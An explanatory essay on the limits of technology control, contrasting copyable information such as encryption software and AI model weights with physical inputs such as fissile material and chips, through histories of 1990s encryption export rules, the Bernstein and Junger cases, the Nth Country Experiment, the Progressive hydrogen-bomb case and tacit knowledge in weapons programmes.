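# Copyable Information, Physical Inputs and the Limits of Technology Control

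## What can be copied and what must be made

Technology control is the effort by governments, and sometimes by firms and scientific bodies, to limit who can obtain or use technologies that can cause serious harm. Its tools include secrecy, inspections, licences for buyers, and export controls, which require a licence before listed goods, software or technical information go to foreign countries or persons. Much of the practice developed around nuclear weapons after 1945. Governments have since extended it to germs, chemicals, computer code and artificial intelligence, with very uneven results.

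Politics explains some of the unevenness, and much of the rest comes from the physical nature of what is being controlled. An encryption program, which scrambles messages so that only the holder of a key can read them, is a file. Someone who has it can send it to a thousand people and still have it. Enriched uranium has been processed in an industrial plant to concentrate the isotope that fuels reactors and bombs. Whoever hands over a kilogram of it no longer has it, a guard can lock it up, and an inspector can weigh it. A government fairly plainly cannot control the program as it controls the uranium. It is harder to say how far a government can control most dangerous technologies, which fall between these two, such as a laboratory procedure that needs a special ingredient or an AI model that needs special chips.

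### Dual use and the economics of information

Uranium and encryption are both dual-use technologies, meaning that they have valuable civilian uses and seriously harmful ones. In *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Harris (2016) quotes a 2009 European regulation that defines dual-use items as those with both civil and military uses. She contrasts it with a definition from American biology that covers legitimate technology someone could misuse for bioterrorism. According to MIT MIx's *Dual-Use Readiness Model*, US export rules count potential use in terrorism and weapons of mass destruction as well as military use. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) point out that information technology is dual-use whether the test is military use or harmful misuse.

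Taken literally, the idea of dual use covers nearly every technology. Tucker (2010), in *Double-Edged Innovations*, gives the example of a hammer, which can be a tool or a murder weapon, and limits his study to innovations that would let someone do markedly more damage than existing technology allows. The same report describes how British chemical-weapons scientists at Porton Down turned Amiton, a pesticide that had proved too toxic for farming, into a nerve agent. In that case study, Caitríona McLeish and Brian Balmer argue that nothing in the chemical made this inevitable, and that officials had to go looking for it.

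In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow explained that information is expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to reproduce. If a program costs F to write and c to copy, then supplying n users costs F/n + c per user, which falls towards zero as n grows if c is close to zero. An enrichment plant also has a large fixed cost, but each additional kilogram of enriched uranium still needs its own ore, electricity and machine time. Arrow also saw that information is hard to sell, because any buyer can become a competing seller, and a buyer who has examined the information well enough to judge it already has it. He worried that private firms would therefore do too little research. The same ease of copying makes information about a dangerous technology hard to contain, because anyone who receives it can pass it on.

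Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use leaves no less for others, and excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. A file is non-rival, while a chip or a kilogram of uranium is rival. A secret is both non-rival and excludable as long as everyone who knows it keeps quiet. A thief who steals a batch of uranium has only that batch, and the owner still controls the rest. If a thief copies a secret file and posts it, however, the owner permanently loses the ability to keep others from using it.

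### Four tests

Four questions make the contrast usable on other technologies. Each concerns the core of the technology, the part that does the work.

Can someone with one specimen copy it cheaply without going back to the original maker? Can anyone recall the item once it has reached the wrong hands? Can an authority know roughly who holds how much of it? Can a user do without it by substituting something else or reaching the same result another way?

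Control is easiest when people cannot copy an item or do without it, and when authorities can both count and recall it. The easiest of these conditions to forget is that people cannot do without the item. Even if a government can count every unit of an ingredient, it gains no leverage if a dozen others would work as well. A step is a chokepoint when every user must go through it and few suppliers control it.

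| | Copy it? | Recall it? | Count it? | Do without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, such as an encryption program | Yes, at almost no cost | No | No | Often; others can write an equivalent |
| Laboratory protocol (written instructions for a procedure) | The text, yes; the skill, no | No | No | Sometimes, with enough expertise |
| Reagent (a substance that laboratory work consumes) | Usually not; someone must make each batch | Unused stock only | At the supplier | Depends on substitutes and other suppliers |
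| Advanced chip | No; it takes a highly specialised factory | Yes, if found | Largely, through sales records | Hard for the largest AI models |

Tucker (2011), in *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?*, draws on a distinction from the sociology of science between explicit knowledge, which people can write down, and tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice and personal contact. A published protocol conveys only explicit knowledge. People dispute how much protection the need for tacit knowledge gives, because better tools and ready-made kits can do work that once required practised skill.

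Some physical things are also hard to control, because they can be copied and are hard to count. Tucker compares weapon-grade uranium and plutonium with disease-causing bacteria and viruses. The nuclear materials do not occur in nature in that form, are expensive to produce and emit radiation that instruments can detect at a distance. The microbes occur in nature and multiply by themselves, so nobody can keep track of their quantity.

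### Embodiment, and the trouble with DNA

Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, had already used a version of this distinction in his edited volume *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012), which rated fourteen emerging technologies on their risk of misuse and on how readily governments and others could govern them. Michael Moodie's review of the book for the Arms Control Association, *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, lists its five measures of governability: the technology's maturity, the number of scientific disciplines it combines, its rate of advance, its spread across countries, and its embodiment, meaning whether it consists mainly of hardware, intangible information, or both.

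Tucker thought that assessing risk by looking at materials and equipment no longer worked for biology and chemistry, where technologies were, as Moodie quotes him, "often based on intangible information rather than on specialized materials and equipment". Moodie adds that a government can hope to eliminate a threat that rests on materials but can only manage a risk that rests on knowledge, and that the tools for managing it were few and weak.

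The only one of the fourteen technologies to score high on both risk and governability was hardware, a class of miniature chemical reactors. This suggests that physical technologies may be easier to govern, but embodiment was only one of five measures and cannot fully explain the result. The ratings were also the judgements of a group of experts, and Moodie doubts that another equally competent group would have reached the same ones in every case.

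Robert Hunt Sprinkle (2013), reviewing *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security*, found embodiment hard to define and traced it to the hardware and software of computing. He reports that Alexander Kelle, who contributed the chapter *Synthetic biology with standard parts* (2012), objected that DNA encodes information and is also tangible. Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) likewise describes DNA as the physical material that encodes biological functions in living systems. A researcher can design a genetic sequence on a computer and email it, but a commercial supplier has to make and ship the corresponding molecule. Once the molecule is inside a living cell, the cell copies it without the supplier.

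Kelle's point weakens the case for sorting technologies into two groups by embodiment. Most technologies combine information with material, and a person who lacks any required input cannot use them. The useful question is which required input is scarcest, because no more people can use a technology than can get that input. For a nuclear weapon, it is the fissile material. For an encryption program, the only physical requirement is a computer, which nearly everyone has.

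CISSM (2023), the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland, identifies one difficulty of the current dual-use problem as the fact that emerging technologies are "largely intangible rather than physical". This common generalisation may well be true, but a technology that is mostly information can still depend on physical inputs that someone can count.

An input that is scarce today may also be an ordinary purchase in twenty years. In his preface to the Harris volume, Robert Rosner observes that any budget laptop with free modelling software now has far more computing power than the Manhattan Project had, and that high-precision machine tools have become commodity products.

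### Comparisons across technologies

Harris places three technologies on a spectrum adapted from a 2006 study by the US National Academy of Sciences, with nuclear technology the easiest to govern, information technology the hardest, and biology in between. According to her table of their characteristics, fifteen countries had plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel as of 2016, and fewer than ten supplied such technology and reactors. In biology, a group of cooperating states controlled exports of more than 125 pathogens and toxins and nine categories of equipment, which were held by laboratories of every kind in many countries. Cyber weapons needed no special materials or facilities, and billions of computers could run them. In the volume's chapter on cyber weapons, Herbert Lin found no meaningful choke points where governance could operate.

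The order fits the four tests well, but it is weaker evidence for them than it looks, because Harris's three technologies also differ in other ways, which she lists. Nuclear technology began as a government military project, governments are still the main actors, and everyone has known since Hiroshima what it can do. The large cyberattacks she reviews killed nobody. With only three cases, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from metal that can be counted and how much from fear and state ownership. Her table also notes that the most ambitious cyber operations are hard to carry out, and that turning a pathogen into a working weapon remains difficult even as making the pathogen gets cheaper. Computers are as physical as centrifuges, but there are too many of them to control.

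In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), a political science paper, Vaynman and Volpe make a comparison that sounds similar to the four tests, but they ask when rival states can verify an arms control agreement with each other. Their two dimensions are distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Integration is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy, which matters because inspectors who come to check one thing will see others.

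In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to freeze the number of ballistic missiles each had. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the missile force, so the Americans wanted on-site inspections. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles were kept in hardened silos, while space rockets still stood on open pads. The Americans therefore stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments reached agreements.

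These dimensions are distinct from the four tests. Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium to the gram and still not know whether its owner wants electricity or a bomb. Vaynman and Volpe code nuclear technology as hard to distinguish but confined to a few uses, and they argue that this confinement is why states could accept intrusive inspections. They code cyber weapons as hard to distinguish and present everywhere, a combination they call a dead zone, and governments have considered limits on these weapons without agreeing on any. The dimensions overlap somewhat with copying, since Vaynman and Volpe treat low marginal cost as a sign of integration and files are very cheap to reproduce.

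By their own coding, 23 of 29 historical episodes strongly support their predictions. However, they studied only weapons and the platforms that carry them, leaving out components such as microprocessors and support functions such as cryptology, so the evidence doesn't cover chips or encryption software. They expect that most of what they left out would count as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which would put it in the dead zone, but they also note that states have had little to gain from mutual limits on it.

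### What an AI model consists of

A modern AI model is a very long calculation, mostly multiplication and addition, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The form of the calculation may be simple and public, and the model's weights are the numbers that determine the result. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills about 140 gigabytes. That file fits on a cheap portable drive, and modest software turns it into a working model. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, while developers of closed models keep them on their own machines and sell access as a service.

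Training produces the weights. The developer starts with more or less random numbers, then repeatedly runs the model on enormous amounts of text or other data, measures how far its outputs are from the right ones, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. For the largest models this takes months and a great deal of money, but the resulting set of weights does not need to be made again. Small-scale further training, called fine-tuning, can change how a finished model behaves at a tiny fraction of the original cost.

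Inference means running the finished model. Each answer takes far less calculation than training did, but a service with millions of users, or one user running thousands of copies, still needs many chips at once. The weights are non-rival, meaning that two people can hold the same file without getting in each other's way, but they cannot both use the full capacity of the same chip at the same moment.

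Compute is the processing power, chiefly from specialised AI chips, used for training and inference. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. American laws on AI commonly set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips would take about four months. Training on that scale therefore requires a large, expensive collection of hardware that somebody has to buy or rent. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double edged tech* suggests that regulating this hardware could be an alternative to regulating AI software, which it considers inherently difficult. It adds that reliably identifying a risky accumulation or unauthorised use of compute is not yet fully possible and needs further hardware research.

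## Encryption software: when the copy is the whole capability

Encryption software is hard to control by all four tests. The program scrambles a message using a mathematical procedure and a key, which is a number that the correspondents keep secret. Any ordinary computer can run it, so anyone who has the file can scramble messages as well as its author can. A competent programmer without a copy can often write an equivalent from published mathematics.

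American export rules in the early 1990s covered encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short output that nobody can feasibly reverse. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, thought this absurd because a programmer could build an encryption system around any of several public hash functions. He wrote a program called Snuffle partly to demonstrate this. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), an appeals court opinion in the lawsuit that followed, the code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function. The government restricted Snuffle even though the code could not encrypt anything until someone added an unrestricted hash function.

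A person who has the file may still be unable to use it. In a 1999 experiment, Alma Whitten and J. D. Tygar gave twelve people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt an email with PGP, then the best-known encryption program for the public. Only four succeeded. Most people rely on the encryption built into products they already use, and governments had much more influence over those products than over the mathematics.

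### Keys, licences and munitions

The United States put encryption on its Munitions List in 1954, when nearly all the buyers were military. American agencies intercept and read foreign communications, and officials argued that the spread of strong encryption would let foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers hide theirs. Under the State Department's arms export rules, Bernstein had to submit his ideas for government review, register as an arms dealer and apply for a licence, according to EFF's *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*. (EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, is a digital rights group that supported his lawsuit.)

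For companies, the length of the key mattered most. A key of k bits has 2^k possible values, and an attacker with no better method has to try them one by one. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A machine that tested a million a second would try them all in thirteen days, and a thousand such machines would take less than twenty minutes. A 128-bit key has 2^88 (about 3 × 10^26) times as many values, too many for anyone to search.

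In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency, agreed with software publishers on fast approval for products with 40-bit keys. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, therefore produced two editions. Both used 128-bit keys, but the international edition revealed 88 of the bits, leaving an attacker only 40 to guess. The American edition was so much trouble to get that most users, even in the United States, ended up with the international one.

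The government also tried to allow strong encryption while keeping the ability to decrypt it. Its Clipper chip, designed for the NSA for use in telephones, had a publicly announced backdoor that let officials decrypt calls. Manufacturers did not adopt the chip, academics found serious flaws in the backdoor, and the government had given up on it by 1996.

### PGP and the printed book

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program with strong encryption, in 1991. It soon spread on the internet and outside the United States. Federal investigators opened a criminal case against Zimmermann, then dropped it in early 1996 without charging him. A conviction might have frightened other programmers, but it would not have removed the copies of PGP that people already had.

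Supporters also found a legal way to export PGP. In 1995 MIT Press published its source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book. When version 5 came out in 1997, supporters shipped printed volumes of its code to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and reassembled the program. The work was slow, but only one group had to do it, because everyone else could then download the result.

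The export rules that the Commerce Department issued at the end of 1996, as the Ninth Circuit describes them, exempted encryption source code printed on paper but covered the same text on a floppy disk or CD-ROM. The government reserved the right to restrict printed code that a machine could easily scan. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, asked the department about his textbook on computers and the law. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), officials told him that he could export a printed chapter containing encryption code without a licence, but would need one for an electronic version if the text contained controlled software.

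### From 40 bits to free export

The Commerce Department had taken over because President Clinton moved civilian encryption off the Munitions List in November 1996. The new rules were still strict. Putting encryption software on the internet legally counted as exporting it unless the publisher took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it. Officials judged applications case by case against "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline, and rejected applicants could not challenge the decision in court.

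The department denied encryption software several exceptions that applied to other software. Exporters needed no licence for ordinary software that was already publicly available (the published exclusion, which matters again for AI models) or that came out of fundamental research. There was also an exception for software that foreigners could already get elsewhere. Clinton's order declared that exporting encryption could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and that foreign availability was not a question for the courts.

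Companies could now export software with 56-bit keys if they promised to add "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain the keys, by the end of 1998. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. The government allowed 56-bit exports without key recovery in 1999, by which time keys of that length no longer offered buyers much protection.

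The large change came in January 2000, when a rule allowed exports of any encryption product to "individuals, commercial firms, and other non-government end-users" (quoted in Fromer, 2001, *Sixth Circuit Classifies Computer Source Code as Protected Speech*). Products that officials classified as retail no longer faced a limit on key length after review, and publicly available source code got its own exception. Some restrictions remained, including those on embargoed countries and military encryption.

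In June 1999 Lance Hoffman's team at George Washington University published a survey that counted 805 encryption products made outside the United States, from 35 countries. That was 149 more than in December 1997. Britain made the most, followed by Germany and Canada. At least 167 of the products used strong algorithms such as Triple DES and IDEA, and the team judged foreign products to be about as good on average as American ones.

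The survey is good evidence that a determined buyer did not need an American supplier. It is weaker evidence about what most people used, because it counted products rather than users, so a program with fifty customers counted as much as one with a million. American policy also helped foreign products spread. The survey covered products developed in the face of US export rules, and those rules gave foreign firms a market in which their strongest competitors could sell only weak encryption. Foreign firms also benefited from American openness, because the US government had published its Data Encryption Standard in the 1970s and programmers anywhere could implement it.

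### Bernstein and Junger

Bernstein sued in 1995. In 1996 a federal district judge, Marilyn Patel, held that source code was speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that block publication in advance, and in 1997 Patel ruled that the Commerce Department's licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Popular accounts often credit the courts with ending the controls by ruling that code is speech, but Patel suspended her order against enforcing the rules while the government appealed.

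On 6 May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel upheld her judgment by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government had argued that code is different because it can control a computer. The majority answered that source code cannot run until another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a machine executes, and that expression does not lose protection because it has a practical function. It held the licensing rules invalid because they applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked procedural safeguards.

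The majority called its holding narrow. It did not say that all software is expressive ("Much of it surely is not") and offered no opinion on object code, which is what most users of an encryption product run. It also did not rule out every prior restraint on national security grounds. Earlier cases allow one where publication would directly and immediately endanger the nation, and the government had not claimed that Bernstein's code would. A licensing rule with clear criteria and quick access to a judge might have been upheld.

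Judge Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to communicate, but thought its main purpose was to build an encryption machine and that most people who obtained it wanted the machine. Judge Bright joined the majority but acknowledged the force of Nelson's view, and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

The decision never took effect. The Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999), a press release of 21 June, announced that the government was asking for a rehearing and that the export rules remained in force. On 30 September a majority of the court's active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel. Their order, the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), also withdrew the May opinion, so that opinion binds no court. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing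 could happen, and in April 2000 the appeals court sent the case back to Judge Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. In 2003 Patel ruled for the government because Bernstein lacked standing (a sufficient personal stake to sue), according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

*Junger* is the appellate ruling on encryption code that still stands. Junger wanted to post encryption programs on his course website, and a district court had held that such code was too functional to count as speech. On 4 April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The judges said the code's function still matters when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it. The government must show that the harms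 are real and that its rule will reduce them, and national security can outweigh the interest in free exchange.

The judges held that source code is protected speech, but they did not strike down the export rules. They sent the case back for the district court to consider the January 2000 version of the rules, including whether Junger could still challenge it. The decision therefore left open how much regulation that protection would prevent.

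Fromer thought that even this went too far. She compared source code to a recipe, which can teach a cook or simply direct a machine. In her view, Junger's code deserved protection because it was meant to teach students. Code that a browser downloads and runs without anyone reading it probably does not, and she noted that most source code sent over the internet was of this kind. The same argument has since come up over files for printing guns.

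### What the controls achieved

The controls delayed the general use of strong encryption, but they did not keep it from anyone determined to have it. PGP was available from 1991, yet most people were still browsing the web with 40-bit keys years later. If the aim was to keep ordinary traffic readable to American intelligence for another decade, the controls may have worked quite well. Outsiders cannot measure that benefit, because the agencies do not publish what they could read.

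The harm is easier to see. American firms had to sell weaker products abroad or maintain two versions. In a 1996 National Research Council report quoted by the Ninth Circuit, vendors said they had reason to keep quiet about their complaints because they depended on the regulators. Americans often installed the weaker version too, which made their credit card numbers less secure.

Some of the damage appeared fifteen years after the rules had changed, because web servers and browsers still contained code for export-grade encryption, which almost nobody needed any longer. In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack that exploited export versions of RSA. RSA is a method for agreeing on keys, and its security depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number. The export versions used numbers of only 512 bits. An attacker positioned between a browser and a website could alter the browser's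 opening request to ask for the export version. Many servers still supplied the weak key, and a bug made many browsers accept it although they had not requested it. The attacker could then factor the number, which by 2015 took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing, and read or change the traffic.

Two months later a group that included some of the FREAK researchers published Logjam, a similar downgrade attack on Diffie-Hellman, another method for agreeing on keys. Logjam exploited a flaw in the protocol itself. The researchers spent a week on calculations for one 512-bit number that many servers shared, and could then break an individual connection in about a minute. They estimated that this exposed 7 percent of the million most popular websites.

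The limit that the government imposed on encryption for reasons of 1990s intelligence policy outlasted the rule because people kept copying it from one version of the software to the next. Copying made this weakened encryption hard to remove, just as it had made strong encryption hard to suppress. Browser and server makers could at least push out updates, a remedy that a government trying to suppress PGP never had.

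### Which cause ended the controls

Copying, foreign suppliers and commercial demand were separate causes that happened to coincide in this history. People often cite the history as proof that information cannot be controlled, but that conclusion does not separate the effect of copying from the effects of the other two.

Copying explains why the controls could not deny encryption to a motivated person and why nobody could have reversed its release, but not why the law changed. The government kept its restrictions for nearly nine years after PGP's release in 1991. Authorities can keep a law long after copying has defeated efforts to enforce it. In 2007 someone published a key that unlocked copy-protected HD DVD and Blu-ray discs. The licensing body demanded that websites take it down, but users reposted it until the news site Digg gave up deleting it. The American statute against breaking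 copy protection remained in force.

Foreign suppliers undermined the argument that American export controls kept encryption out of foreign hands. Hoffman's team had counted more than 650 foreign products by the end of 1997, but the government had announced a year earlier that such products did not settle whether exports should be controlled. Foreign competition made the controls expensive mainly because American companies had customers to lose.

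The timing of the change in export law fits commercial demand better than it fits the ease of copying. Banks had needed strong encryption for wire transfers since the 1960s, and regulators had handled them case by case. With the growth of electronic commerce, every online shop needed it by the late 1990s. The January 2000 rule also fits this explanation, since it freed sales to individuals and companies but left foreign governments, the main intelligence targets, outside the general permission. Commercial demand was probably the main reason the law changed, with foreign suppliers making that demand hard to refuse.

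This is an inference from dates, and the lawsuits complicate it. In September 1999, four months after the *Bernstein* panel ruled against the government, the White House announced that it would relax the rules. Officials may have wanted to change them before a larger panel or the Supreme Court forced a change.

The controls also worked only on some people. Netscape complied because it was a company with an address, revenue and lawyers, and its compliance determined which encryption millions of people used. Volunteers with scanners in Europe were not exposed in the same way. A government that regulates identifiable firms can influence how a copyable technology reaches the general public, even when it cannot keep specialists from getting it.

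### A technology that mostly protects its users

Encryption is in one important respect a poor guide to dangerous technologies, because it mainly protects the people who use it. The *Bernstein* majority stressed this, noting that email was easy to intercept and that giving out a credit card number was risky. When more people encrypt, thieves and spies have fewer easy targets. The main drawback of releasing encryption software was that investigators and intelligence agencies lost some access, and they had other ways to get it back. In 2016, for example, the FBI dropped its demand that Apple write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone after a third party helped the bureau get into the phone.

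Encryption has offensive uses. Ransomware gangs encrypt their victims' files and sell them the key, and criminals hide their planning with the same programs that protect banks. Still, the world could live with the release of strong encryption, and most people came to depend on it. The release turned out well because of what encryption does, since a program for shutting down power stations would have been just as easy to copy.

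The encryption case supports the claim that a government can't get back a small, useful file once people have it, but not the claim that release is usually harmless. It may also be a poor guide to how long controls last. A technology used mainly for attacks has few lawful customers, so it lacks the commercial pressure that did much to end the encryption rules. A government could therefore find it politically easy to keep controls on it for decades. The controls' practical value would then depend on whether a copy had already leaked and on what else a user needed besides the file.

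## Weapon designs and laboratory protocols: when information is not enough

Anyone can copy a weapon design as easily as an encryption program, but no computer can run it. Someone still has to obtain the materials, make the parts and get them to work. A laboratory protocol likewise does nothing until someone with the right supplies carries it out well. When such information leaks, the government loses the secret for good, but the people who read it may still be years away from a weapon.

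### A bomb design from open literature

In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, began a secret project to find out how hard it would be for a country without access to classified information to design one. It assigned the work to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the "Nth country problem", intelligence analysts' term at the time for the question of which country would get the bomb next.

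The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington that obtains declassified government records, has published the surviving documents. The physicists had to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, powerful enough that a few would give a small nation real influence in foreign affairs. They could read only unclassified literature, though the laboratory gave them computing time and unclassified technical help. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions.

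The laboratory expected Dobson and Selden to finish the design in a year. They completed their final draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and staged a "hypothetical test" the next April. Decades later, Dobson recalled that James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, had told them the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima.

The Department of Energy cut the major conclusions from the 1967 summary report before releasing it. It also removed the list of unclassified publications that the three physicists had read, presumably to keep others from using it as a guide. In the surviving text, the physicists judged their design credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. A State Department notice described their result as a workable design.

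By the mid-1960s, then, secrecy about basic design gave little protection against capable people. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, and put these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. But they had chosen the harder of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because it was the more interesting problem, and they said the simpler type would have taken them much less time.

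Nobody built the device, and the design was a small part of what a real country would have needed. Getting the design for free would have saved a government three salaries, while an appendix to the report estimated that the plants to produce the plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Under the American Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment it exists, whoever thinks of it. This doctrine, known as "born secret" or "born classified", covered the ideas of the Livermore physicists, who held security clearances. In 1979 the government tried to apply it to a writer who had no clearance.

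Howard Morland, an activist, had used unclassified sources to write an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a radical American magazine. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, the experts agreed that his information was accurate. Government witnesses thought it could help others build a bomb, while defence witnesses thought scientists already knew it.

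Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* quotes the judge, Robert Warren, as saying that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would damage press freedom, but a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". In March he issued a preliminary injunction, one of the few in American history to stop a publication in advance. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) found that the government had satisfied both the Act and the constitutional test for a prior restraint. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might let a medium-sized nation develop the weapon faster.

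The magazine asked the judge to reconsider. Its lawyers argued that the article's key concepts were already in the public domain (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, U.S. District Court, W.D. Wisconsin, 1979). A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union had found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, which was there because officials had declassified it by mistake. The injunction stayed in place until other newspapers printed the information. The government then abandoned the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No appeals court ever decided whether the government may treat a private citizen's own deductions as born secret.

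The lawsuit probably made matters worse for the government. It drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of Morland's guesses, as the sociologist MacKenzie points out in *Knowing Machines*. A table of nuclear programmes in his 1995 study with Graham Spinardi, a version of which is in the book, lists five countries that had certainly built hydrogen bombs, all of which had tested one by 1968. India announced a hydrogen bomb test in 1998 and North Korea in 2017, each more than a decade after its first nuclear explosion.

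No rush of new hydrogen bombs followed the article, but this does not show that it was harmless. A hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, so the article was useless to anyone who did not already have one. Written information may have been very useful to a country that did. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made the move faster than the Americans had. Warren's worry about medium-sized nations was therefore more reasonable than the popular image of a bomb built in a basement.

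### The argument from tacit knowledge

The usual explanation for why designs do not turn easily into weapons is that making them requires tacit knowledge. The argument has four steps.

1. Making the weapon takes skills that nobody has fully written down.
2. People pass such skills on by working together, so documents do not carry them.
3. A newcomer who has only the documents must develop the skills again, at something like the original cost.
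4. Few groups can afford this, so a leak does not give most of its readers the weapon.

The wartime history of Los Alamos is good evidence that unwritten skill matters. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who became its director, thought about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. The physics was largely in place when work began in 1943, but the laboratory's technical staff grew to about 3,000, mainly because engineering tasks that physicists had thought simple turned out to be hard.

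MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said the programs left out important physics and that only experienced people knew when to trust them. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook on design and given up. Newcomers took about five years to become useful.

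Some of this testimony came from people who opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had reason to stress how much they learned from tests. The sociologists reply that laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not dispute the role of judgement. A more serious problem is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons, and a crude one may need much less judgement.

The Soviet programme is strong evidence that documents alone do not give a team the skill to build a bomb. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the first American plutonium bomb. The Soviet team set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Yuli Khariton, who led the team, recalled that they had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although some of its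 scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

Livermore's early record is more ambiguous. The laboratory opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's files, but its first two test devices fizzled. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis attributes the failures partly to missing skill. But Livermore had deliberately tried new designs instead of copying old ones, and experienced designers might have failed with them too.

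There is much less evidence that a newcomer needs anything like the original effort. Every foreign programme had to produce its own uranium or plutonium while it worked on the design, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. The five foreign countries that had tested a bomb by the mid-1990s all seem to have succeeded at the first attempt, although North Korea's first test, in 2006, was much weaker than planned. Newcomers also know that a bomb is possible, which the Americans did not know in 1942, and the Nth Country physicists listed this among their advantages. The physicists' success counts against the argument, since no weapons designer taught them, but does not refute it, because they never had to make anything.

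Iraq is the best evidence that few can build a nuclear weapon, even with money. Before the 1991 Gulf War it bought a great deal of specialised equipment from Western companies and collected the open literature thoroughly, but after some fifteen years it had no bomb. Inspectors found that a shortage of skilled people had held it back. An Israeli air raid that destroyed its reactor in 1981 had also held it back.

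This record fits well with Dennis's conclusion that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a national programme, but will make it fail more often early on, cost more and take longer, which gives other governments time to notice and respond. He cites news reports that China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, and judges that this help hardly sped up Pakistan's programme.

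In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that the world could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons if their designers died without training successors. They conceded that someone willing to take short cuts might assemble a crude device fairly quickly. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, had been warning since the 1970s that the only real obstacle to such a device was the nuclear material itself. If he was right, the need for tacit knowledge gives least protection against people who would settle for a crude device, and stopping them depends mostly on controlling the material.

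### Biological weapons programmes

Since germs are much harder to control than plutonium, a lack of skill has to account for more of the difficulty of making biological weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that it does in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, studied the archives, and found that the programmes rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they spent. Experience matters more with living organisms because they react to how people handle them and behave unpredictably. *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (Adalja, 2015) lists her cases as the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 after its attempts at biological weapons had failed.

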